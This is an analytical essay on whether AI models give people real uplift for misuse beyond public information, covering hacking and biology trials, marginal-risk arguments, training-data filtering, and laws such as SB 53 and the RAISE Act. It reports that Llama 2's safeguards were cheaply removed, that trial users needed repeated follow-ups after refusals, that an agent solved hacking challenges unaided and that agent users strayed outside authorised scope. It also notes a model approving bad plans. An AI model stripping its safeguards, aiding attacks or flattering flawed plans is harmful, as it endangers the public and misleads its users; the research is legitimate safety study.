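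This is better evidence about tacit knowledge than about public information. A support worker's skill is largely in the text of their chats, so an assistant can learn it from the replies of a company's best workers, which nobody outside the company could find with a search engine. A general-purpose chatbot can pass on know-how in this way only if experts have left some record of how they work, and a laboratory notebook records very little of how a skilled technician handles a pipette.

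### Programming

Programmers have had free manuals, open code and question-and-answer forums for decades. In early 2025, METR asked experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). These developers already knew their code well, so they had less to learn from a model than a beginner would. They also spent time directing the model and checking its work.

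That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first experiment (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

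One reason is that between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out even one such task can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the long task, the measured saving is zero.

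In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. People may spend some of the time they save on tasks of little value. METR also has reason to think the answers are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier research had overestimated how much AI helped them.

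None of these figures shows whether a model lets beginners write programs they couldn't have written before. The New South Wales experiment comes closer to answering that question. Students with ChatGPT outscored students with Google by 20 points on introductory problems. The Google group had access to an enormous amount of free programming help, so the difference strongly suggests that a model adds something to public information.

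### Trials of hacking

Security training often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial using such challenges that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. Both groups attempted three chains of tasks.

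Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds, but the differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast. The novices' gain in speed was not statistically significant either.

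Suppose 40 novices attempted the chain without AI and 30% finished, while another 40 attempted it with AI and 48% finished. An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size couldn't establish it, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 points worse with AI to 39 points better.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some of the basic skills they lacked, or the motivation to carry on. This fits the idea that models are good at explaining jargon and background, which beginners need most at the start. A trial that counted only early steps would have overestimated how much further people could get. Safeguards probably reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up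 at least three times.

Experts sometimes gain more from AI than novices do. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams had weaker results. An expert may get more from an agent by giving it better instructions and noticing when it goes wrong. But teams chose whether to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may also have been the best organised or the most practised with it.

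RAND's result went out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when programs stopped responding. In the original trial, people with chatbots had up to eight hours and almost always failed the harder challenges.

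Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent can now complete these challenges. They did not test this on new novices, but their inference is less speculative than predicting what a novice could do from a model's score on a biology test. A chatbot's user has to understand each reply, act on it and report the result, whereas this agent did all of that itself. Nobody was defending the practice systems, though. A real organisation may notice an intruder and shut them out, and its defenders can use AI too.

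Agents working alone still have trouble with larger targets. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which an organisation lets people attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The researchers paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and gave a coding agent to one person in each pair, chosen at random. Each participant then had eight hours to test an identical copy of a practice network.

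| | With the agent | Without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher and reported more findings than the person without it. The gain was large for most people, but the highest score overall went to someone without the agent. Participants without the agent also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with it reported, 11 of them serious.

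Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It scored 76, above the average for people who were using it, but it never got into the internal network. These participants may have contributed something the agent lacked, unlike the novices in the biology tests, who often did worse than the models they were using. The participants most often stepped in to tell the agent what to do next. A single run is weak evidence, though, because 7 of the 20 people with the agent didn't get in either.

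The agent also made people less careful about the limits of their permission. Fifteen of the 20 participants who used it tested something outside the authorised part of the network, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without it. This is a serious problem for a professional tester, but it would not offset the agent's benefit in the same way for a criminal, who has no permission in the first place.

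The study by Yu and colleagues shows that agents can add a great deal in a field where people have published methods and training material for years. They did not design it to measure uplift for beginners, and its participants were not novices in the sense used in the biology trials.

### What criminal cases can show

Researchers can't recruit criminals for a trial, but AI companies can look for misuse in their own records. Aguirre and colleagues note that the first real cases of people misusing AI for cyberattacks have appeared. These cases matter because the people involved have real motives and may work much harder than a paid volunteer.

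Suppose a company finds that a customer who asks very basic questions about programming has used its model to write working malware. The conversations would show that an unskilled person got a harmful result with a model's help. If the customer also couldn't fix small errors without asking, the conversations would be good evidence that this person relied on the model for this particular program.

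They would not show what the customer would have done otherwise. Before language models, unskilled attackers depended on malicious code written by more skilled programmers, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. Without a model, the customer might have bought or copied a program and committed much the same crime, or might have given up. If the model only replaced another supplier, the uplift could be small, although a cheaper or more flexible supplier could still make attacks more common.

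The cases that companies report also can't show how often people misuse models. A company sees only its own users and catches only some of the offenders among them. It has no records of people who run a model on their own computers. If a company reported 10 cases one year and 40 the next, misuse might have quadrupled, but the company might also have four times as many users or have become better at catching offenders.

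### What carries over to physical work

Quick feedback may explain some of the difference between these fields. A support worker soon learns that a customer still can't log in, and can try something else. People in the medical trial handed in their answers without learning whether they were right, so those who were confident but wrong had no reason to go back to the model.

But quick feedback also helps people without a model. Suppose an attempt takes five minutes and has a 10% chance of success, and a model raises that to 20%. The average time to succeed falls from 50 minutes to 25, but almost anyone with a free day would succeed either way. If each attempt takes a week and the user has eight weeks, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 57% to 83%. Good advice can therefore matter more when feedback is slow. But bad advice also wastes a week each time, and the user has few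 chances to find out whether the advice was good.

Relying on a model without understanding everything it writes is safer when errors are easy to notice. A program that crashes produces an error message, which the user can copy word for word or an agent can read directly. Failures in a laboratory are often harder to notice and describe. But a program can also run without an error message and give the wrong answer, and a beginner may not think to check it.

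When work is done wholly on a computer, an agent can also do it for the user. This may be why RAND's challenges went from nearly impossible for novices to easy for an agent so soon after the trial. Newer models would have helped too, and Sperisen and colleagues did not test the effects of the agent and the newer models separately. In a laboratory without robots, somebody still has to handle the materials, however good the model is. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many novices completed their laboratory tasks with and without 2025 models.

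However, physical projects also include work at a computer, such as choosing components and a method, which many people got wrong in that trial's DNA task. An agent with access to the right files might make these choices for a novice, much as Claude Code worked through the hacking challenges. Someone would still have to carry out the procedure by hand, and most of the people who had chosen correctly did not finish it.

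## Does public information limit the risk?

People often put the public-information argument in a single sentence: the information is already out there, so a language model adds little risk. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. What the model tells its user is already public.
2. Anyone able to act on that information could have found it without the model.
3. The remaining barriers are materials, skill and intent, and a model does not lower them.

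If all three claims were true, the added risk would be small. The claim that the information is public gets the most attention and is largely correct, but the argument depends equally on the other two, which are harder to defend.

### Public facts and particular advice

In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of biological weapons, because they provided nothing new "beyond what is already available on the internet". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites this conclusion in support of its own. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis from autumn 2023, lists ways for beginners to learn biology without AI, including high-school courses, free videos, student competitions and job training for drug manufacturing. Scientific papers also describe methods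 in detail so that other laboratories can repeat the work. Batalis concludes that the barrier to scientific information is low even for beginners, although producing anything also requires successful laboratory work.

This is true of individual facts but less true of advice about one person's situation. For example, in the DNA task of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, every fact behind a good answer could be public even though the answer itself was not.

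*Propaganda or Science*, an essay attacking the case for banning powerful open models, proposes a "Principle of Substitution", under which anyone who thinks models are dangerous needs evidence that they provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. This is a better test than whether each fact is public, because it takes into account who can find the information.

### Acting on advice and finding it

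Following an instruction often takes less knowledge than finding it. Tax law is public, for example, but a freelance illustrator who could never work out from the statutes how to deduct part of the rent can still fill in the form correctly when an accountant says which figure goes in which box. The claim that anyone able to act on information could have found it is more plausible for work in which every step requires judgement, because the same judgement would help with the search.

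The trials on written tests count against the claim that public information limits the risk, because novices with models gave answers that similar people with only the internet had failed to find. But those trials only required people to write down their answers. In the laboratory trial, where people had to do the work, those with models were no more likely to finish than those without, so the claim remains unsettled for physical projects.

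The time required also matters, because someone who could find and combine the sources in a year of evenings might give up in the second month. Whether that person could eventually find the information therefore has little to do with the risk.

### Materials, skill and intent

Peppin and colleagues emphasise that getting information is one early step of many in causing biological harm, which also requires equipment, materials, laboratory skill and a way to use the result. They found no studies connecting better access to information with success at the later steps, and recommend that researchers analyse the whole process instead of testing only what information models can provide.

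*Propaganda or Science* turns this into a "Blocker Principle", under which a model matters only if a lack of information is what stops people. By the essay's reasoning, if other barriers make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1%.

When a project needs knowledge, materials and skill all at once, help with one can matter even if another is the larger barrier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 people who try can get the materials and do the physical work, and that 20% can work out what to do. If the two are independent, 1 in 5,000 succeeds. If a model raises the 20% to 80%, 4 in 5,000 succeed. That is four times as many successes, even though materials and skill are still by far the larger barrier. The essay's conclusion would hold if 95% of people already had the knowledge, because a model could then add at most about 5% to the number of successes.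 The other barriers limit the total number of successes, but the percentage by which a model can raise that total depends on how many people lack the knowledge.

The argument also depends on the barriers being more separate than they are. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, argues that some kinds of knowledge help people get past shortages of equipment and supplies, and that automation and outsourcing may make physical bottlenecks less important. Knowledge can replace some skill too. In the DNA task, many people who seemed to lack bench skill had in fact chosen the wrong components beforehand.

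Intent is the hardest barrier to study. Batalis shares Sandbrink's concern that chatbots could draw in people who had assumed such a project was beyond them. *Propaganda or Science* asks why chatbots in particular should have this effect, when videos, textbooks and community laboratories could have it too. One possible answer is that a chatbot responds to a person's own plan, often with encouragement. Nobody has measured whether this makes people more likely to try.

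### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make the most careful version of the public-information argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They consider open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. They define the marginal risk of these models as the risk to society from deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search. Marginal risk is broader than uplift, which concerns what a person can do, because it also depends on how many people attempt misuse and how well others can defend against them.

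The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be correct, but isn't enough by itself to show that risk has risen.

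One of the six was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023). They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pose as terrorists and find out whether they could obtain a dangerous virus. Participants had one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version refused nearly every openly malicious request. The other, whose safeguards developers had removed, nearly always tried to help.

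No participant got all the necessary information, though one came close. Gopal and colleagues asked the altered model the missing questions, and it could answer them. They estimated that it could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour if the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". Few novices could do that, and the participants lost considerable time to false information the model had made up. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what the model contained than of what a beginner could get from it.

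The larger problem is that nobody attempted the task with only a search engine. Participants could also search the web while using the models, so their progress can't be credited to the models alone. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study gave no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk. A member of the study's team later agreed in an online discussion that a search-engine group would have made the work much more rigorous, but stood by the warning about future models.

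Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was public, and replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They claimed that models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their exercise could not test it because it had no comparison group.

People have long been able to make fake sexual images of someone with photo-editing software, but Kapoor and colleagues also judged that open image models added considerable risk, because they made it much easier for people without expertise to produce such images of a specific person. By contrast, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because good tools already existed and defenders could use the new ones too. An existing alternative therefore limits the added risk only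 if it is nearly as easy to use.

In biology, Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet, though they warned that dismissing the possibility of future risk "would be irresponsible". They based this conclusion mainly on four studies, of which only the RAND and OpenAI trials compared people with and without models and published enough detail to assess. Both trials used models from 2023 and were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The evidence of added risk was therefore weak, but the trials gave little support to the stronger conclusion that the models added no meaningful risk. Later trials on written tests and plans have found large benefits, so that part of the review is out of date. Its point about the later steps still stands, because the laboratory results remain inconclusive.

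Developers now assess marginal risk less against the internet and more against other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, calls its model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That may be correct, but if open-weight models already add a great deal to what people can do with a search engine, Beam could add just as much and still count as immaterial. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but notes that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines.

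### Knowledge between the unwritten and the obvious

There is also a more theoretical reason to doubt that chatbots can help. Some knowledge, such as the feel of a pipette, can't be put into words, so a chatbot can't pass it on. If somebody has written the knowledge down clearly, a search will find it, so the chatbot seems to add nothing in either case.

This reasoning leaves out knowledge that people can put into words but a novice cannot find, understand or apply. The novice may not know the term to search for. The right page may use language that only specialists follow, or give correct advice for slightly different equipment. Practitioners may never have written a point down because they all consider it obvious. Uplift over the internet has to come from this middle category, and the dispute is largely about its size.

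Nobody has directly measured the size of the middle category, but the trials give some idea. On Zhang and colleagues' written tests, novices with models answered about 12 more questions in every 100 correctly than novices with only the internet, so at least that share of the questions belonged in the middle category for them. The true share is probably larger, since models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

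For laboratory work, the best evidence comes from the notebooks of people who had access to language models during the DNA task. About half of those who did not finish had made a wrong choice that a sentence of good advice could have corrected, but the models often gave wrong advice about that choice. The share of failures that good advice could correct sets an upper limit on how much a model can help, and the actual benefit depends on the quality of its answers and on whether the user asks.

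How much a model adds to public information changes over time and differs between people. A trained biologist knows the terms and can adapt a method, so less of the literature is out of reach without a model. A clear new tutorial reduces what a model adds because everyone can use it, including people without a model, though a model may have written the tutorial. Better models could add more by explaining in words what used to require a teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some systems can already give tailored troubleshooting advice over live video and audio.

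### Two historical cases

The Nth Country Experiment was a well-known test of whether information was the obstacle to designing a nuclear weapon. In 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists with new doctorates to design one using only public sources. A third joined a year later. After three years, the physicists had a design they considered credible, and the laboratory told other government agencies that the experiment had succeeded (National Security Archive, 2025).

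The historian Alex Wellerstein is unconvinced by people who cite the case as proof that secrecy had stopped mattering. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that the government has censored the passages that would show whether the design worked. In what remains of an official critique, the reviewers doubt the designers' confidence in their predictions. The most favourable evidence Wellerstein found was a remark that one of the physicists recalled decades later. Documents released since Wellerstein wrote confirm that the laboratory called the project a success, but they don't show how well the design would have performed.

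Even if the design would have worked, the result supports only part of the public-information argument. The designers ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and James Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the official briefings, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Public information was enough for them to produce a design, but it took them three years, and they built nothing. The National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material, which no document or chatbot can supply, the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

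The experiment's supervisors allowed the physicists to communicate with them only in writing, because a surprised expression might have given something away. They evidently thought that an expert's reaction to a proposal could be valuable even when the expert stated no new fact. This is especially relevant to chatbots because, unlike textbooks, they react to a user's plan. But a chatbot's reaction is worth much less than an expert's if the chatbot approves bad ideas, as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes did in Anthropic's planning exercise.

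In the 1990s, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars, committed members and some trained scientists, but failed to produce a working biological weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) takes this as evidence that such weapons are much harder to make than many people had claimed. The cult did make a chemical weapon, and killed people with it in two attacks. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed former members, said in a talk that biology takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can follow a recipe (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, CNAS, 2011). The cult had the same access to public literature in both fields, so a shortage of published information probably doesn't explain why it succeeded only with the chemical weapon.

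The case is less helpful for judging what a chatbot would have changed. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that if the cult had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. In that case, good advice on one step would have achieved nothing, but good advice on every step might have achieved a lot. But some causes of the failure had little to do with knowledge. The leaders exaggerated their progress to please the head of the cult, and they stopped work several times because they feared the police. Bleek also attributes much of the failure to bungling that a later group might avoid.

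### Stored facts and general skill

If a model helped mainly by supplying particular facts, its developer could reduce that help by leaving those facts out of the training data. Removing them would do less if the help came from general skill at reading, reasoning and explaining. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still well above the previous model's 33%.

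Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The simplest explanation is that most of the ability came from general skill at programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. But the filter may also have missed relevant material, since ordinary programming texts often discuss security flaws so that people can fix them. The score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

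Biology may be different. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering texts on dual-use biology out of models' training data, using harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous knowledge. The results suggest that filtering can be an important safeguard for open-weight models. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail to remove it deeply. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises later work in which undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards.

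In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers tried to produce models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They removed short passages rather than whole documents, which preserved more of the harmless text. Filtering reduced medical performance more in larger models, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

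These results don't contradict Moonshot's. A program's weaknesses are in its code, where a good programmer can find them by reasoning. Many biological facts are accidents of evolution, so a model that has never read them can't easily work them out. The tests also differ, because the biology studies mostly measured what models knew, while a hacking test measures whether they can complete a task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that a higher score on a test of chemical knowledge does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability.

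Public information also limits how much filtering can achieve. A filtered model with a search tool could look up the missing papers, as a person could, and it would have the general skill to explain them. The model would then still provide uplift, even though the facts came from the web. Gopal and colleagues found a hint of this when they gave their altered model extra training on published papers about the virus and its answers did not noticeably improve.

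### Many novices or a few experts

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most. There are far more novices than experts, and the Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate misuse risk. But experts start much closer to success. Batalis thinks chatbots mainly help experts work faster, because experts can already read the literature and carry out the methods.

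The calculation below uses invented numbers to compare the two groups. The number of extra successes is the number of people who would have tried anyway multiplied by the increase in their chance of success, plus any successes among people who would not otherwise have tried.

| Invented case | People who try | Chance without a model | Chance with a model | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
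| Experts | 3 | 10% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Novices, small gain | 300 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.12 |
| Novices, larger gain | 300 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.57 |
| Novices, small gain, twice as many try | 300 without, 600 with | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.27 |

In the first two cases, the model multiplies novices' chance of success by five and experts' by 1.5, but experts account for more of the extra successes. Novices would account for more if their gain were somewhat larger or if the model led more of them to try. A trial of 150 people could not detect any of the changes for novices, because probably no one in either group would succeed. Trials therefore have to use easier tasks, and researchers have to guess how the results carry over to harder ones.

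Both sides cite the same estimate of how many people have the necessary skills, but interpret it differently. Peppin and colleagues write that the necessary skills and materials may be limited to "only 30,000 people globally", and treat this as a formidable barrier. Gopal and colleagues are concerned that "as many as 30,000 researchers" have the laboratory skills, and worry that models will help others get round the need for training. If these people are already capable, a model adds little to what each can do, and its effect depends on how many others it could bring up to their level.

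Experts may also benefit earlier than novices, because they can use a model that would mislead a novice. If so, trials with novices would be late to reveal the risk from trained people, such as the virologist who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work.

### Help that a company can withdraw

A web page stays public if anyone has kept a copy, but a company that hosts a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model. This control is a reason to restrict a hosted model even when all the information it provides is public, because users then lose its help with explanation and troubleshooting, which the web does not provide.

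Open-weight models differ because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or see what anyone does with them. The interactive help these models give is therefore as permanent as the public information it draws on. Removing Llama 2's safeguards cost about $200, according to Gopal and colleagues, who estimated that training such a model from scratch would cost millions.

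Restricting hosted models therefore delays access to this help, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If the gap for biological advice is similar, people will be able to download models that give the help only hosted models can give today within about half a year.

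The delay may be longer for an individual, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and most people who use them go through a hosting service, which can also monitor users or cut them off. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe because its developer could restrict it. If the hosted model's safeguards are easy to get around, an open model of the same ability adds less risk.

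*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that further training can weaken an open model's safeguards after release, so comparing the model with other tools on the day of release does not settle how much harm it could eventually enable. The framework recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a new comparison. But if a new comparison shows that the added risk is no longer small, the developer can't recall the copies already released.

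## How laws and company safety thresholds treat public information

A rule can restrict dangerous help based on whether the help is available elsewhere or on what people can do with it. California and New York laws use the first test, while AI companies' safety policies mostly use the second. The two tests can give different results when every fact in an answer is public but the explanation is not. American judges and legislators faced this problem long before language models existed.

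### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said all of it came from unclassified sources. The US government asked a federal court to stop publication. The government said much of the information in the article was not public, but also claimed the power to censor public information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

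In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) sided with the government in March, partly because the article contained ideas that he could not find in public sources. He also considered what the writer, Morland, had added to the public facts. Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise which information was relevant and to ask the right questions. Warren compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the millions of people who could look at that photograph could have done the calculation.

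Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists. But he thought a medium-sized country might use it to avoid "blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner. People now make much the same argument about language models, although a model can also answer questions about a user's own project.

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction because newspapers and other publications had printed related material. He refused in June. The other articles mentioned some of the key ideas, but speculatively and in general terms, whereas Morland's account was accurate, detailed and complete.

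According to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The government classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. The government gave up after a newspaper published another letter, from a private citizen, that revealed the secret. An appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979.

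So no higher court decided whether the government may restrict a compilation of public facts. Suppressing one compilation achieved little once other people could make their own. But the physicists who identified the sources had the skill that Warren had described, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary reader could have done the same.

Officials who classify documents also consider how pieces of information combine. According to a guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, an unclassified component can become classified when someone links it to a classified project.

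### Teaching as well as publishing

A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so. It applies only if the person providing the instruction or information intends it to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

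The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how the law came about. Bomb-making instructions spread online after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and the Senate approved a ban that year. House and Senate negotiators replaced the ban with a Justice Department study. The department found that criminals used such manuals and that they were readily available on the internet and elsewhere. It still recommended a modified ban, which Congress eventually passed.

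People can therefore be prosecuted under section 842(p) even if the information they shared is public. Someone who coaches a would-be bomber from a library book can commit the crime, but a librarian who lends the book without knowing the reader's plans does not. The requirement of intent or knowledge also helps the law survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service reports that lower courts have rejected free-speech defences from people who knowingly gave instructions for a specific crime.

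When a chatbot explains a procedure and answers follow-up questions, it is closer to teaching than to publishing. Section 842(p) applies to companies as well as individuals, but an AI company seldom intends its model to help with a violent crime. If a user tells the model about a plan for such a crime and no employee reads the conversation, it is less clear whether the company knows about it. Congress wrote the law with human teachers and distributors in mind, and its wording doesn't settle this.

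### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates companies that train the largest AI models. It requires the biggest of these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. One such risk is that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

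California's SB 53 does not count risk from information as catastrophic risk if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so the term covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An analysis from the California Legislature lists the exception among the amendments to the bill. The exception affects what companies have to assess and report under SB 53, and does not make any particular answer legal or illegal.

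Four answers that a model might give to the owner of the small telescope show how much depends on the wording:

| Answer | Is it public in a substantially similar form? |
|---|---|
| A definition of "airmass" | Yes, in many glossaries |
| A published method rewritten for a beginner, with the missing background | Arguable, because the facts are the same but the explanation is new |
| One ordered plan assembled from a dozen websites | Arguable, because every part is public but the plan is not |
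| The likely cause of a strange dip in the owner's own graph | No |

A company that compared answers with public sources fact by fact could exclude the first three, and might argue that even the fourth only applies public facts about dust and cameras. A company that compared whole answers could safely exclude only the first. The wording favours comparing whole answers, because the phrase "in a substantially similar form" would add very little if only the facts mattered. In addition, the exception covers "information", while the risk it qualifies comes from "assistance", which naturally includes troubleshooting.

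On this reading, help with explanation and troubleshooting can still count as a catastrophic risk when all the underlying facts are public. But the law does not define "substantially similar form", and companies are the first to interpret it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely adopted the fact-by-fact reading might be able to rely on that exception.

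The phrase "expert-level" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the quality of the help or to the level of ability that the user reaches. If the help has to be something only an expert could give, explaining basic terms may not qualify, even though a novice may need that most. SB 53 doesn't specify whose ability should improve.

The words "other than a foundation model" are clearer. They stop a company from excusing its model's answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same one. They may not cover an answer copied from a chatbot onto a website, because the website could count as a separate source. This gap could grow as people publish more text written by models.

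A company can also commit itself to more than SB 53 requires. The law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises to measure how much its model helps novices must do so even if most of the information in the model's answers is public. It can weaken the promise later, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### New York, Europe and Congress

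The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains an almost identical exclusion, with both the phrase about expert-level assistance and the exception for public information. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, contains the same exception.

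The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has no comparable exclusion for public information. Its 2025 safety chapter describes the risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do. A model that only explained public papers could meet that description if its explanations let many more people act on those papers.

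U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill keeps California's exception but replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", and adds cyber weapons to the list (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

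This change could broaden the bill's coverage in one way and narrow it in another. Help no longer has to be expert-level, so a model that explained the basics to a beginner could count. But the new phrase lacks the words "other than a foundation model", so a company could argue that assistance is already publicly available if anyone can download a competitor's model that gives the same help. The separate exception for information still excludes other models from the comparison, so the bill would treat information and assistance differently.

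Other federal proposals offer less to compare. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill about catastrophic risks from AI, including biological and nuclear threats, but Semafor reported that they had not released the text. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would ban by what they can do, regardless of whether their answers are public.

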